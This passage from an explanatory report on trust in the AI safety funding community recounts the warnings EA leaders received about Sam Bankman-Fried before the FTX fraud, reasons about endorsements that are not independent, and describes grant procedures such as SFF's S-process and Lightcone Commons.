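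The two accusations show how the field's closeness has damaged its reputation. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, had warned in the 2024 interviews that outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust the field's stated motives when those motives lead to the same results as seeking power would. No one knows how many people have lost trust for this reason, and some of the field's critics would have opposed its aims however it was organized.

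In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the longest of these attacks, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) recounts the rationalists' history, including abuse within the community, and asks why its former members should now have the public's trust on AI. According to a summary by the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), which published a translation, the central complaint is that the people who evaluate AI companies and the people they evaluate belong to one core circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. The summary calls for compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside oversight.

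A central circle of fifty people who all know one another is quite possible in a field of more than 1,000. Fifty people form only 1,225 pairs, so they can stay in touch however many newcomers arrive. But an outsider would struggle to confirm the circle's size, because the field's largest funder generally keeps such ties private.

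## When a trusted insider commits fraud

Leading members of effective altruism vouched for Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until a few months before the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2018, people in the movement who had worked with him had warned some of those leading members that he was dishonest.

The fullest account of who knew what is TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023. It draws on interviews with seven people, most of whom spoke anonymously, and on emails and documents from the time. The leaders concerned said very little, though one of them, the philosopher Will MacAskill, gave his own version a year later.

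### A trading firm among friends

MacAskill, who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), met Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, in 2013. MacAskill persuaded him to take a highly paid job in finance and give the money away, which members of EA call earning to give. After working at the trading firm Jane Street, Bankman-Fried co-founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, in the autumn of 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA. They planned to donate half the profits.

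Almost all of Alameda's early staff came from EA, and so did its money. According to TIME, the investor Luke Ding put in $6 million and Jaan Tallinn lent $110 million in Ether, a cryptocurrency. People who knew the firm said it would have needed months to raise a similar sum elsewhere, and on much worse terms. Alameda's first offices were downstairs from MIRI's. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, recalls in *A personal reflection on SBF* (2023) that Bankman-Fried lived in a group house a few blocks from his own and employed several of Soares's friends.

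Redwood and several other safety organizations started much as Alameda did, with colleagues who shared an aim and a donor who already knew them. But Alameda had raised almost $4 million for each of its 30 or so employees, and a trading firm can lose its money within hours.

### The walkout of April 2018

Within months, some staff were alarmed. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at Alameda, told TIME that the firm didn't know how much money it had and lacked a clear record of its trades. Another former colleague tried to introduce ordinary financial controls and kept finding dangerous shortcuts that Bankman-Fried had taken and often concealed. Early executives also believed that he had agreed to own 40% of the company and that he had then registered himself as its only owner.

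In early April 2018, four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive, and said they would leave if he refused. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of misreporting numbers and not telling investors about poor results. They wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". Bankman-Fried sat in silence, then left the room. The next day he told them he was staying. All four resigned, and about half the employees quit too. Mac Aulay, an Australian whose visa depended on her job, soon had to leave the country.

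Those who left still disagree about how much of the quarrel was over honesty and how much was over bad management. Either way, more than a dozen people with friends throughout the movement had just left the same small firm, and in a circle with this much network closure, the news should have driven away Bankman-Fried's other partners.

### What the leaders heard

Four people with knowledge of the conversations told TIME that Mac Aulay and others warned three leaders, MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, about Bankman-Fried in the weeks before the walkout and the months after it. They questioned his honesty, his control of the company and his relationships with subordinates. At least three people cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. One person complained in an email to other leaders that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor".

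Bouscal was with Mac Aulay just after one of her calls with MacAskill, and got the impression that he simply believed Bankman-Fried. Bouscal is a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay, so she is not a neutral witness. But according to a senior member of EA, some of the people judging Mac Aulay's warning distrusted her because of old disputes at CEA. In a small circle, someone who brings bad news about one colleague has often fallen out with another.

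Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019. When TIME asked why, CEA did not reply. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions because an independent investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. Nobody accused the three of a crime. None of the people who gave the warnings said they had reported a specific crime or foreseen a fraud on this scale.

MacAskill explained his silence in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024). His own lawyers had opposed any public statement. By March 2023 he had a blog post ready, but the law firm running the investigation objected so strongly that he thought it might resign if he published it.

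MacAskill's account of 2018 differs from TIME's in emphasis. He says he heard about the dispute only after it was over. People described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, bad at handling conflict and always wanting to double down. MacAskill relied mainly on the investor most closely involved, who kept some money in Alameda and saw no need to remove Bankman-Fried from CEA's board. The people who left had expected Alameda to fail. When it and FTX appeared to be hugely successful, MacAskill concluded that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had grown up. He adds that in 2022 some of the former critics advised the FTX Future Fund, accepted grants from it or kept a large part of their savings on the exchange. Several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment read this part of his account and told him it was accurate.

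One reader noticed that MacAskill remembered only complaints about competence, whereas TIME's sources said they had told him about dishonesty. The executives' document supports TIME's account of what they believed in April 2018, but it can't show what anyone later told MacAskill by phone. MacAskill has good evidence that some critics changed their minds. One of them wrote that he had "conceded epistemic defeat" and come to see Bankman-Fried as no worse than other hard-nosed businessmen.

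The critics' reason for changing their minds was much weaker. Prosecutors say the fraud began in 2019, so part of the success that seemed to prove the critics wrong depended on customers' money. Another reader pointed out that people who stayed on good terms with FTX also kept their access to a lot of funding, while those who kept away suffered for it. The critics may have been sincere, but their change of heart was poor evidence that Bankman-Fried had become honest.

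### The largest new donor

After the walkout, Bankman-Fried rebuilt Alameda in Hong Kong with a small group of allies, and in the spring of 2019 he started FTX. By 2022 he was the most important new donor in AI safety. The FTX Future Fund, led by Beckstead, granted more than $160 million in less than nine months. By TIME's count, about $33 million of this went to organizations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million to CEA and $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, where he sat on the advisory board.

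Both sides gained credibility from the connection. MacAskill described himself on a podcast as "remarkably aligned with Sam", and Bankman-Fried said in one FTX advertisement that he was in crypto to do good on a global scale. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter that year, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk texted back, "You vouch for him?" MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to humanity's long-term future.

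MacAskill later wrote that he only wanted Musk and Bankman-Fried to talk, and that he kept in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half of an enormous fortune. But when Musk asked whether he could trust Bankman-Fried, MacAskill described the man's goals. Someone with excellent goals may still misreport numbers to investors, as Alameda's former executives had said Bankman-Fried did.

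### Collapse, prison and repayment

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. By the sentencing judge's figures, customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Bankman-Fried had told customers their money was safe while he spent it on property, political donations and investments. A jury convicted him on seven counts in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. That month, The Straits Times reported that he had also asked President Trump for a pardon (*Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon*, 2026).

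The grants then became a liability, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover gifts that a company made shortly before it failed and use the money to repay creditors. Effective Ventures, CEA's parent organization, paid FTX's estate about $26.8 million, as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. In *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, Effective Ventures told supporters that all of this money had either come from FTX or been used with the original donor's approval.

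Safety organizations faced the same problem. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center said it would return a $1.25 million grant. The estate asked a court to make the Center for AI Safety hand over records about $6.5 million it had received, and sued Lightcone to recover about $5 million. An organization that had already spent its grant on salaries could owe money it no longer had. A dishonest donor can do more damage than a dishonest grantee because one donor supports so many groups at once, yet funders usually think of the grantee when they weigh the risk of trusting the wrong person.

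Effective Ventures had commissioned the investigation that kept MacAskill quiet. The law firm Mintz held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Halperin, the lawyer who led the investigation, wrote that testimony at the trial was consistent with that finding. Britain's Charity Commission was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly after the collapse to protect the charity's assets and deal with conflicts of interest.

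Few critics had accused the leaders of knowing about a crime, which is the charge these findings clear them of. The broader question is whether they had heard enough to look further before taking tens of millions of dollars, and Effective Ventures did not publish the investigation in detail. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, written by one of its leaders, goes further than the findings and acknowledges that the organization made mistakes that harmed the community.

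### Why the warnings did not travel

Many of the people who knew most could not speak freely. According to a commenter on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, most of those directly involved in early Alameda signed confidentiality agreements in return for severance pay when they left. The commenter knew of only one employee who had not. Such an agreement can suit both sides, since the employee gets money and the firm avoids a public dispute. It is worse for people who deal with the firm later, because they have no say in the agreement and never learn what it covered.

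Soares, for example, was well placed to hear about problems at Alameda. In early 2018, several friends told him they had been hurt in the conflict there. He sympathized but didn't ask for details, because he had a policy of ignoring community drama and the firm seemed to be finished. In late 2020, a friend told him stories that made Bankman-Fried sound ruthless and willing to break handshake agreements. Soares believed the friend had signed an agreement not to criticize Alameda, so again he did not pry. He urged the friend to go public and offered support, but the friend declined, having already told various people in the community to no effect.

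Soares now thinks he should have asked more questions in private and then pestered the people who had ignored his friend. He ran an organization one floor above Alameda's first office, yet until the week FTX collapsed he believed that Alameda had closed in 2018 and that FTX had replaced it. When a cryptocurrency trader asked him outright that same week whether Bankman-Fried had stolen customers' money, he said he would be pretty surprised.

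In the discussion of MacAskill's reflections, another person reported having put the risk of FTX customers losing their funds at 10% a year in November 2021, and at 5% the following March. They were thinking of hackers and bad investments, not theft. They had also heard that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly and propping up the price of its own tokens, and they passed all this on to someone who later could not remember most of it. Attempts to discuss it more widely failed because people were busy or afraid to share sensitive information.

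Members of the forum disagreed afterwards about whose job it had been to put the fragments together. One had taken some concerns to CEA's community health team and found it short of resources. Another thought the team handled disputes between individuals, and would not have expected it to judge whether a business was well run. CEA also had a formal check on donors, but the formal and informal systems each lacked information that the other had. From early 2021 CEA paid an outside firm to research every donor who gave more than $20,000 a year, but the firm would not know what Alameda's former staff had told CEA's co-founder unless he passed it on.

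When responsibility is this unclear, telling more people may not help. As an invented example, suppose someone who knows they are the only person to have heard a warning has a 50% chance of investigating it. If ten people hear it and each assumes that one of the others will deal with it, each might have only a 5% chance of investigating. The chance that at least one of them does is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is lower than if only one person had heard it.

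People at Alameda also had reason to fear criticizing Bankman-Fried, whereas closure is supposed to make people fear cheating. One early employee told TIME that his standing in EA and his friendship with MacAskill discouraged people from speaking against him if they hoped to work in the movement. A person who did speak up remembered Bankman-Fried saying that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over any accuser.

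### Three endorsements or one

By 2022, an outsider unsure about Bankman-Fried would have found many respected people willing to work with him. That should have been more reassuring if they had formed their opinions of him independently.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference exact. Start with the odds that someone is honest, and multiply them by how many times likelier the evidence is if the person is honest than if not. Suppose that nine people in ten are honest, so the odds are 9 to 1, and that an honest person is four times as likely as a dishonest one to get an endorsement. After three independent endorsements the odds are

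9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 576 to 1.

The chance of dishonesty has fallen from 10% to about 0.17%.

Now suppose the second and third referees are only repeating the first one's opinion. Their endorsements add no evidence, so the odds of honesty are 9 × 4, or 36 to 1. The chance of dishonesty is then about 2.7%, nearly 16 times as high, although the listener has heard the same three endorsements.

In the earlier example, a $2,000 check catches 80% of cheats. After three independent endorsements, the check is worth paying for only if a cheat could cost more than about $1.4 million. If the endorsements all trace back to one person, that threshold is about $92,500. A funder can often tell which case applies by asking each referee what they have seen for themselves.

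Friends who live and work together rarely form fully independent opinions, so the true odds are usually between 36 to 1 and 576 to 1. In Bankman-Fried's case, even evidence that seemed independent had a common source. Donors, former critics and outside investors were all impressed by the growth of FTX, which was misusing its customers' deposits.

The same calculation applies to warnings. The repeated endorsements justified odds of 36 to 1 that the person was honest. If a warning is four times as likely about a dishonest person as about an honest one, a single warning lowers those odds to 9 to 1, a 10% chance of dishonesty. Three independent warnings lower them to 36 to 64, a 64% chance of dishonesty. Alameda's executives had discussed their complaints with each other before they confronted Bankman-Fried, so their warnings were not fully independent either. But even at 10%, the $2,000 check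 is worth paying for if a cheat could cost more than $25,000. Leaders who could not decide whom to believe therefore had good reason to investigate rather than drop the matter as one person's word against another's.

### Fraud in other close communities

Financial regulators have long known that swindlers target people who trust them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) calls this affinity fraud. The swindler belongs or pretends to belong to a church, an ethnic community or a profession, and offers its members an investment. The SEC's *Affinity Fraud* (2013) warns that swindlers often persuade respected leaders to recommend the scheme, and that many of those leaders become victims.

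Most of the individual cases are small compared with FTX. An archived page of the SEC's *Affinity Fraud* describes one in which the accused approached elderly members of Jehovah's Witnesses congregations and raised more than $16 million from over 190 investors, about $84,000 each on average. The SEC alleged that this was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC has also brought a case over a $5.9 million Ponzi scheme aimed at African Americans, and another alleging that two relatives advertised their faith to church members in a $20 million fraud.

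In *Have Something in Common with Someone Selling an Investment?*, the SEC notes that victims hesitate to report a fraud because they don't want to embarrass themselves or their group, and hesitate more if a leader they admire is involved. This would be familiar to anyone from early Alameda. The SEC advises investors to research the seller and the investment however honest the seller seems, and to remember that the friend recommending it may have been fooled too.

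FTX fits this description only in part. Bankman-Fried really was a member of EA, and most of the people he defrauded had no connection to it. In a typical affinity fraud, money flows from the group to the swindler. Alameda started with money from EA, but by 2022 much more was flowing from Bankman-Fried to EA. That made the situation harder to judge, because members had little practice at being suspicious of someone who paid their salaries, even if they might have distrusted someone who asked for their savings.

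The FTX fraud is weak evidence that something about EA produces fraud, because a rate can hardly be estimated from one case. One forum member argued that people in the movement had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history, while making up about a millionth of the world's population. That calculation starts from a single enormous case, chosen because it happened. The same writer argued more convincingly that EA supplied FTX with staff, money and a moral purpose, and so was more than just another victim.

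### Professional investors were fooled too

The best defence of the people who vouched for Bankman-Fried is that he also deceived experts. FTX's investors included well-known venture capital firms with strong reason to protect their money, and they lost $1.7 billion. In 2022, forecasters on a public site put the chance of FTX failing its customers at around 1.3%. Anyone who had foreseen the collapse could have made tens of millions of dollars by betting on it. If people with so much money at stake missed the theft, a few philosophers with no access to the accounts could hardly have detected it.

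This is a convincing answer to the charge that EA's leaders should have detected the fraud, but it is less convincing on whether they should have vouched for Bankman-Fried. In the discussion of *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill's post after the collapse, one reader granted that traders and investors understood finance better, but pointed out that MacAskill and the Future Fund's leaders knew more about Bankman-Fried's personality and the people around him. They had been told about the walkout by people who were there, or knew someone who had been.

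The investors' decision was also different, because a venture capital firm expects many of its companies to fail and spreads its money so that no single failure ruins it. It can back a founder it doesn't fully trust if the price is right. Someone who vouches for a friend's character isn't paid to take a risk, and the people who rely on his word bear it. He could have praised the fund's grants or introduced its donor to other people without offering an opinion on the donor's honesty.

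It isn't clear how much would have changed if the leaders had been more careful. Soares thinks a public account of what happened at Alameda might have led EA to keep its distance, lowered Bankman-Fried's reputation a little and left him with somewhat fewer victims. He doesn't claim it would have stopped the fraud. By 2021 FTX could raise money without help from EA, but in 2017 Alameda had depended on that help.

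### Why good intentions were the wrong question

Soares's friend asked him in 2020 whether it would be good or bad if Bankman-Fried became very successful. Soares said he thought it would be good, because he took the question to be about motives and believed that Bankman-Fried sincerely wanted to help the world. So he weighed his friend's stories about broken agreements against his own impression of good intentions, and ended up unsure. He later realized that the stories and his impression did not conflict, since someone can sincerely want to do good and still do a lot of harm along the way.

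Soares generalized this, arguing that few people who damage a community know that they are exploiting it. Most convince themselves that their conduct is justified, so a community that acts only on proof of malice will, he argued, miss most of the harm. He proposed calling people who do such damage "malefactors", whatever their motives, and judging them by the trail of injured people, reckless acts or broken promises they leave behind.

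The courts took a similar view of Bankman-Fried's main excuse. He wanted to show at his trial that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually get their money back. The appeals court held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", as ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports. Fraud still requires deliberate deception, but good intentions about the eventual outcome do not excuse it.

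One reader of Soares's argument replied that intentions still matter, because someone who means well but handles money badly may need only a warning, while someone who means harm should leave. Soares admitted that he did not know how to act on patterns of harm without sometimes punishing innocent people. Abūn ben Sadaqa's fellow merchants, for example, shunned him over an accusation that he later seems to have disproved.

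Both objections are about how to treat a person afterwards, and they have much less force when someone is deciding whether to give that person money or a recommendation. The 2018 planning document accused Bankman-Fried of keeping poor records and misleading investors. A donor or charity that took those accusations seriously could have insisted on an independent review of the accounts without deciding whether he was a good man. A movement whose members trust one another because they share a goal is especially likely to overlook such checks, since its members have learned to look for sincere commitment to the goal.

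Judging people by their record also requires somebody to establish that record, which can take a lot of work. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who had helped run the Lightcone Offices, published the results of an investigation into Nonlinear, a small organization that supported new AI safety projects. He had spent hundreds of hours on it, working part-time for about seven months. Two former employees, whom he gave pseudonyms and paid $5,000 each, alleged that Nonlinear's founders had paid them very little, isolated them from friends and family while they all lived and travelled together, and made them afraid to speak out. The founders denied mistreating anyone. They said that Pace had refused to wait a week for their evidence, and three months later they published a long reply with screenshots of messages, arguing that he had left out much of what the employees received and had repeated false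 claims. Pace had openly said that he was looking for negative information, and the founders were defending their own reputations. Readers spent weeks going through the two versions and still disagreed about whom to believe. All this work concerned the treatment of two employees at one small organization, and no funder could do as much for every applicant.

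## Grant procedures that need less personal trust

To use what people in the field know about one another, a funder with 200 applicants needs a method that takes much less work than Ben Pace's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Jaan Tallinn does most of his giving, has used one called the S-process since 2019. Several people who know the field evaluate the same applicants, and after seeing their work, Tallinn decides how much money each evaluator may direct. The evaluators still rely on personal knowledge, but people who may disagree with them can see and question how they use it.

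### How the S-process works

Organizations first submit written applications. Tallinn chooses the recommenders, who evaluate the applicants and rank them for funding. In 2021 he listed suitable people and picked from the list partly at random, aiming for varied outlooks and a mix of new and returning participants.

The recommenders declare their conflicts of interest and vote on them. Someone who has a conflict with an organization may answer questions about it, but stays out of the discussion and cannot give the organization money.

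Each recommender then draws a value curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do there. The curve can never rise, because an organization should spend its first money on its best plans. Recommenders compare their curves in several long meetings, using software that highlights their biggest disagreements, and can revise them until a deadline. In 2021 they also drew a curve for an imaginary organization called "hold", which represented saving the money for a later round.

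After the deadline, the software has the recommenders take turns. On each turn, it allocates $1,000 to the applicant for whom that recommender rates an extra dollar as most valuable, given what everyone has already contributed.

A small example shows the effect. Two recommenders, A and B, each get four turns of $10,000, and A goes first. A values the first dollar to X at 10 and the first dollar to Y at 6, and both values fall in a straight line to zero at $100,000. B values the first dollar to Z at 8, falling to zero at $50,000, and the first dollar to X at 2, falling to zero at $100,000.

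| Turn | A gives $10,000 to | A's value for the next dollar | B gives $10,000 to | B's value for the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 10 | Z | 8 |
| 2 | X | 9 | Z | 6.4 |
| 3 | X | 8 | Z | 4.8 |
| 4 | X | 7 | Z | 3.2 |

X and Z get $40,000 each. Y gets nothing, because A always has a better use for the money. The software compares A's values only with each other, so multiplying them all by ten would not get X any more money.

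Tallinn decides last. The software already has everyone's curves, so it can simulate the grants that would result from any division of the money among the recommenders (the S stands for "simulation"). If Tallinn trusted only A and gave A all eight turns, X would get $60,000, Y $20,000 and Z nothing.

Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, told Austin Chen of the grantmaking non-profit Manifund that this order also discourages cheating. A recommender might rank a popular applicant low, hoping others will fund it, to save money for personal favourites. A funder who notices can give that recommender less money.

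### One enthusiast is enough

B's low opinion of X deliberately made no difference to the result. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that the system generally favours projects that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone quite likes. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had the opposite problem in 2019, when their pooled scores put vaguely good projects at the top. If the software had averaged A's and B's values, with a value of zero from anyone who ignored an applicant, X would have got at least $50,000 and Z only $20,000.

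An organization with only one champion is also vulnerable if that champion has a conflict of interest. If A had to withdraw from judging X, all of A's money would go to Y, B would still prefer Z on every turn, and X would get nothing. Real rounds have more recommenders, so another one often supports the organization instead.

The latest published round shows both patterns. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), six of the twelve recommenders worked on a main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. MIRI's recommended total was $1.61 million, mostly as a pledge to match other people's donations, and $1.56 million of it came from the freedom group. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves, so many recommenders must have rated it fairly well without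 putting it near the top of their lists.

Recommenders can publicly disavow a grant they dislike, but they cannot block it. The announcement lists two disavowals of a $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company.

The one enthusiast may be wrong. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, an essay on giving, calls this the winner's curse, because thinking better of a project than your peers do is some evidence that you have overrated it. Suppose each of twelve recommenders has a 5% chance of strongly favoring a bad project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The essay's remedy is to ask the people who were not impressed what they know, and the meetings in the S-process give recommenders a chance to do that. Deciding by vote instead would have a drawback, since it would reject the occasional project that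 only one person in the room understands.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $2.01 million in its first round, in late 2019, and recommended $34.33 million in 2025. About $29 million of the 2025 money went to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area (2025)*. The totals in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the 2025 results add up to roughly $146 million. For 2026, the fund planned to give another $20 million to $40 million.

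Tallinn has used his final say to change allocations substantially. The fund had expected the three freedom recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but they directed $14 million. The fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million, slightly less than planned.

### A recommender's account of 2021

Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender in SFF's second round of 2021, which gave away $9.6 million. He had many friends in EA but did not belong to it, and disagreed with much of how it worked. He thought his fellow recommenders had taken the job seriously and had not tried to outmanoeuvre each other. SFF has no formal connection to EA, but most of the money still went to organizations that were openly part of it.

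Mowshowitz thought that reputations and relationships within EA had strongly influenced the decisions, and that the other recommenders largely thought in EA's terms. People who mostly knew each other had to decide quickly who was competent, so general impressions mattered a great deal, and one vague doubt could badly hurt an applicant. His list of ten things that would help an organization get money included associating with insiders while avoiding any clear conflict of interest. Conflict rules cover a recommender's housemate or employer, but not the much larger number of people the recommender has heard good things about.

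Habryka was a recommender in the same round, and his own organization, Lightcone, received money. The rules barred him from funding it, but the other recommenders had just spent hours in meetings with him and could still form a good opinion of him.

Mowshowitz also advised asking for a lot of money. In 2021 a recommender could set only the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money was useless, and how much the line between those two points curved. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to an organization at 8 and stops giving when the value falls to 4. With a straight line, an organization that can use $50,000 gets $25,000. If it persuades the recommender that it could use $100,000, it gets $50,000 for the same first project.

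Money was so plentiful that year that Mowshowitz thought any one recommender, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore mainly had to persuade somebody that funding it was better than doing nothing. Strangers still had to seem trustworthy to people who had never heard of them, though the surplus should have helped them. Mowshowitz explains how this bias could work, but he did not count how many outsiders applied or succeeded, so his account does not show how large it was.

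### Paying first and judging later

A full S-process round takes six to eight months, too long for a project that needs to pay salaries next month. SFF has since added speculation grants. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses trusted people, each of whom gets a budget and can approve an application on their own. The money usually arrives within a month of approval. If the recommenders later decide the organization deserves more, it receives the difference.

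The recommenders' verdict also determines how much the person who made the early grant can give in future. If the recommenders value the grant highly, that person's budget is refilled, sometimes with more than the original amount. People who vouch for a project this way therefore risk having less to give later, as well as embarrassment. The rule also gives them a reason to back projects they expect the recommenders to like, even if they think other projects are better.

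ALLFED, the food-security group that Habryka had doubts about in 2019, benefited from having more than one judge. In 2025 it received a $40,000 speculation grant, and the freedom recommenders then valued its work at $30,000.

The early judgements held up quite well, by the published figures, for organizations that the recommenders went on to support. Organizations on the 2025 list had received about $7.7 million in speculation grants. Seven of them had received a total of $590,000 more than the recommenders later thought they should, or about 8% of the money. The list leaves out any speculation grants to applicants the recommenders rejected, which would be the clearest mistakes.

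Applicants also need a speculation grant to be sure of consideration in the main round, and more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add an application that lacks one, but rarely do. A stranger therefore usually has to convince one of the trusted people who make these grants, some of whom are anonymous, before a recommender will read the application.

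### Nine minutes an application

Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) reports in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that by his second round there were well over 100 applicants, even after the speculation grants had filtered out the weaker ones, and each recommender directed about $1 million. He read most applications once, glanced at a few links and moved on. The most promising applicants might get a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes.

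He was most confident in a project when someone he trusted was working on it or vouching for it, or when he could verify an impressive piece of work, often by examining it himself. Strangers can offer impressive work but can't easily get someone he trusts to vouch for them. He had no doubt that this favoured insiders. He tried to correct for it but expected that he had not done enough, and he apologized to people with great projects that he had lacked the time to investigate.

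Mowshowitz also saw applicants following his own advice. They now asked for far more than they had ever spent and took care to mention respectable connections. By then recommenders could draw value curves with several straight segments, so they could give the first $100,000 a high value and everything after it almost none. Mowshowitz deliberately rewarded modest requests, and at least one recommender penalized greedy ones. Publishing the rules had helped outsiders learn what insiders already knew, but it had also taught everyone how to exploit those rules.

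The time pressure got worse. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recommenders in the 2026 round had more than 200 applications and were expected to spend 30 hours each. That is nine minutes per application, before subtracting time for meetings. Even if twelve recommenders had divided the work perfectly, each applicant would have received only 1.8 hours, whereas Habryka estimated in 2019 that vetting a stranger properly takes at least five. Mowshowitz consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and already knew many of the applicants, yet he still thought the process was breaking down.

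### Showing strangers the reasoning

In the 2026 conversation with Chen, Habryka discussed donors as well as applicants. People who have made a fortune in business are usually too busy to give it away well, so they have to delegate the job. This creates a severe principal-agent problem, because donors can seldom tell whether their money did any good. An adviser who diverted even 5% of a large fortune would take many millions of dollars. Habryka thinks rich people therefore rely on relatives or old friends, whom they trust not to rob them but who may know nothing about the work they are paying for.

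Habryka's example of a better way was the early GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky and his colleagues promised to give money wherever it would do the most good per dollar, and published their reasoning so that strangers could check it. Over many years this earned them a reputation that Habryka believes helped persuade Dustin Moskovitz to trust them with far larger sums. The effect seems to have lasted. The EA Forum post *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* expresses misgivings about so large a grant, but describes GiveWell's openness and its willingness to have its calculations criticized as somewhat reassuring.

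Publishing the reasons for a grant can replace personal trust when readers can check those reasons. A donor who has never met anyone at GiveWell can look up how many children sleep under a bed net and what the net cost. Estimating the value of a year of alignment research takes much more judgement, and some of the Long-Term Future Fund's published reasons rested on private conversations that readers could not check. Donors can still use a written explanation to compare an evaluator's predictions with what happened, though they may have to wait years.

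Habryka says Coefficient Giving has largely abandoned GiveWell's approach, and that it now publishes few explanations outsiders can check and worries more about its funders' reputations. He exaggerates somewhat, since its staff still publish long essays on their strategy, such as the one asking for more founders. But donors can't learn from those essays why one applicant got $500,000 and another got nothing. This hasn't deterred other donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation in 2025, over twice as much as the year before.

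### Habryka's complaints about the fund

Habryka is proud of the S-process but thinks SFF has become too cautious and opinionated in running it. He told Chen about a recent rule that permanently bars anyone who does anything resembling advocacy of violence, even a joke in which a fictional character advocates it. He thinks such rules frighten people and invite political attacks on applicants.

He was angrier about speculation grants. According to him, SFF suddenly stopped them for all advocacy organizations during the 2026 round, after about 25 groups had been led to expect money. He guessed that this held up between $3 million and $10 million. Small groups that had planned on these fast grants would then have to wait for the slower channel.

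His other complaints were about wasted effort. Applicants had to repeat their answers in several forms, and had to explain why they needed money quickly even if they didn't. Recommenders had to look at every application, including those on subjects they knew nothing about. Chen, who had just applied, called the application the most complicated he had ever seen. He also praised SFF for not restricting how recipients spend their grants.

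When Habryka published a list of differences between SFF and the new platform he was launching, people familiar with SFF's rounds answered some of his criticisms. One pointed out that recommenders can consider applicants who have no speculation grant, and that they have to skim all the applications but need not evaluate every one. The same person said that a checklist Habryka had described as compulsory was probably just an AI tool for improving recommenders' notes. Habryka corrected his text. The exchange did not cover the rule on violence or the halted grants, so only his side of those is given here. SFF also opened rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement in 2026, which fits poorly with the charge of caution, though a fund can be adventurous about subjects and still be nervous about politics.

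Habryka had a stake in the argument. He was about to launch a rival, and SFF had recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone the year before.

### Seeing the grants before paying

In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) describes the rival platform, which opened in July 2026. Before promising any money, any large donor can read the applications and the evaluators' arguments, and see exactly which grants would result from backing each evaluator. Donors can rely on an evaluator, bring their own or choose projects directly. Habryka suggests that donors who know none of the evaluators spend about ten hours reading, and that those who want to choose alone spend 50.

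Donors who like the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving in total. Suppose one donor is giving $1 million and wants a project to have up to $100,000, while another is giving $3 million and wants it to have up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, paying $25,000 and $75,000, and the second donor pays the last $50,000 alone. This makes donors less tempted to wait for somebody else to pay.

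Applicants answer four questions and don't need a speculation grant. Lightcone's staff read every application first and rate it from one to five stars, which gives them some influence over what busy evaluators notice. Evaluators don't have to read everything or attend meetings, and nobody can veto another donor's grant. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and Lightcone takes 3%, with discounts for the largest donors.

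The platform asks much less trust of donors than a foundation does, because they can withdraw until the last moment. It does less to reduce the role of acquaintance in choosing evaluators, since a person can become one only if a donor brings them in or Habryka selects them. The first confirmed names included Habryka himself, Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and the head of the Long-Term Future Fund. A new donor can compare the evaluators' arguments, but most of them have known each other for years. Lightcone used a similar method in 2023 for an earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, which gave away $9.62 million. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* said that Lightcone chose evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and referees.

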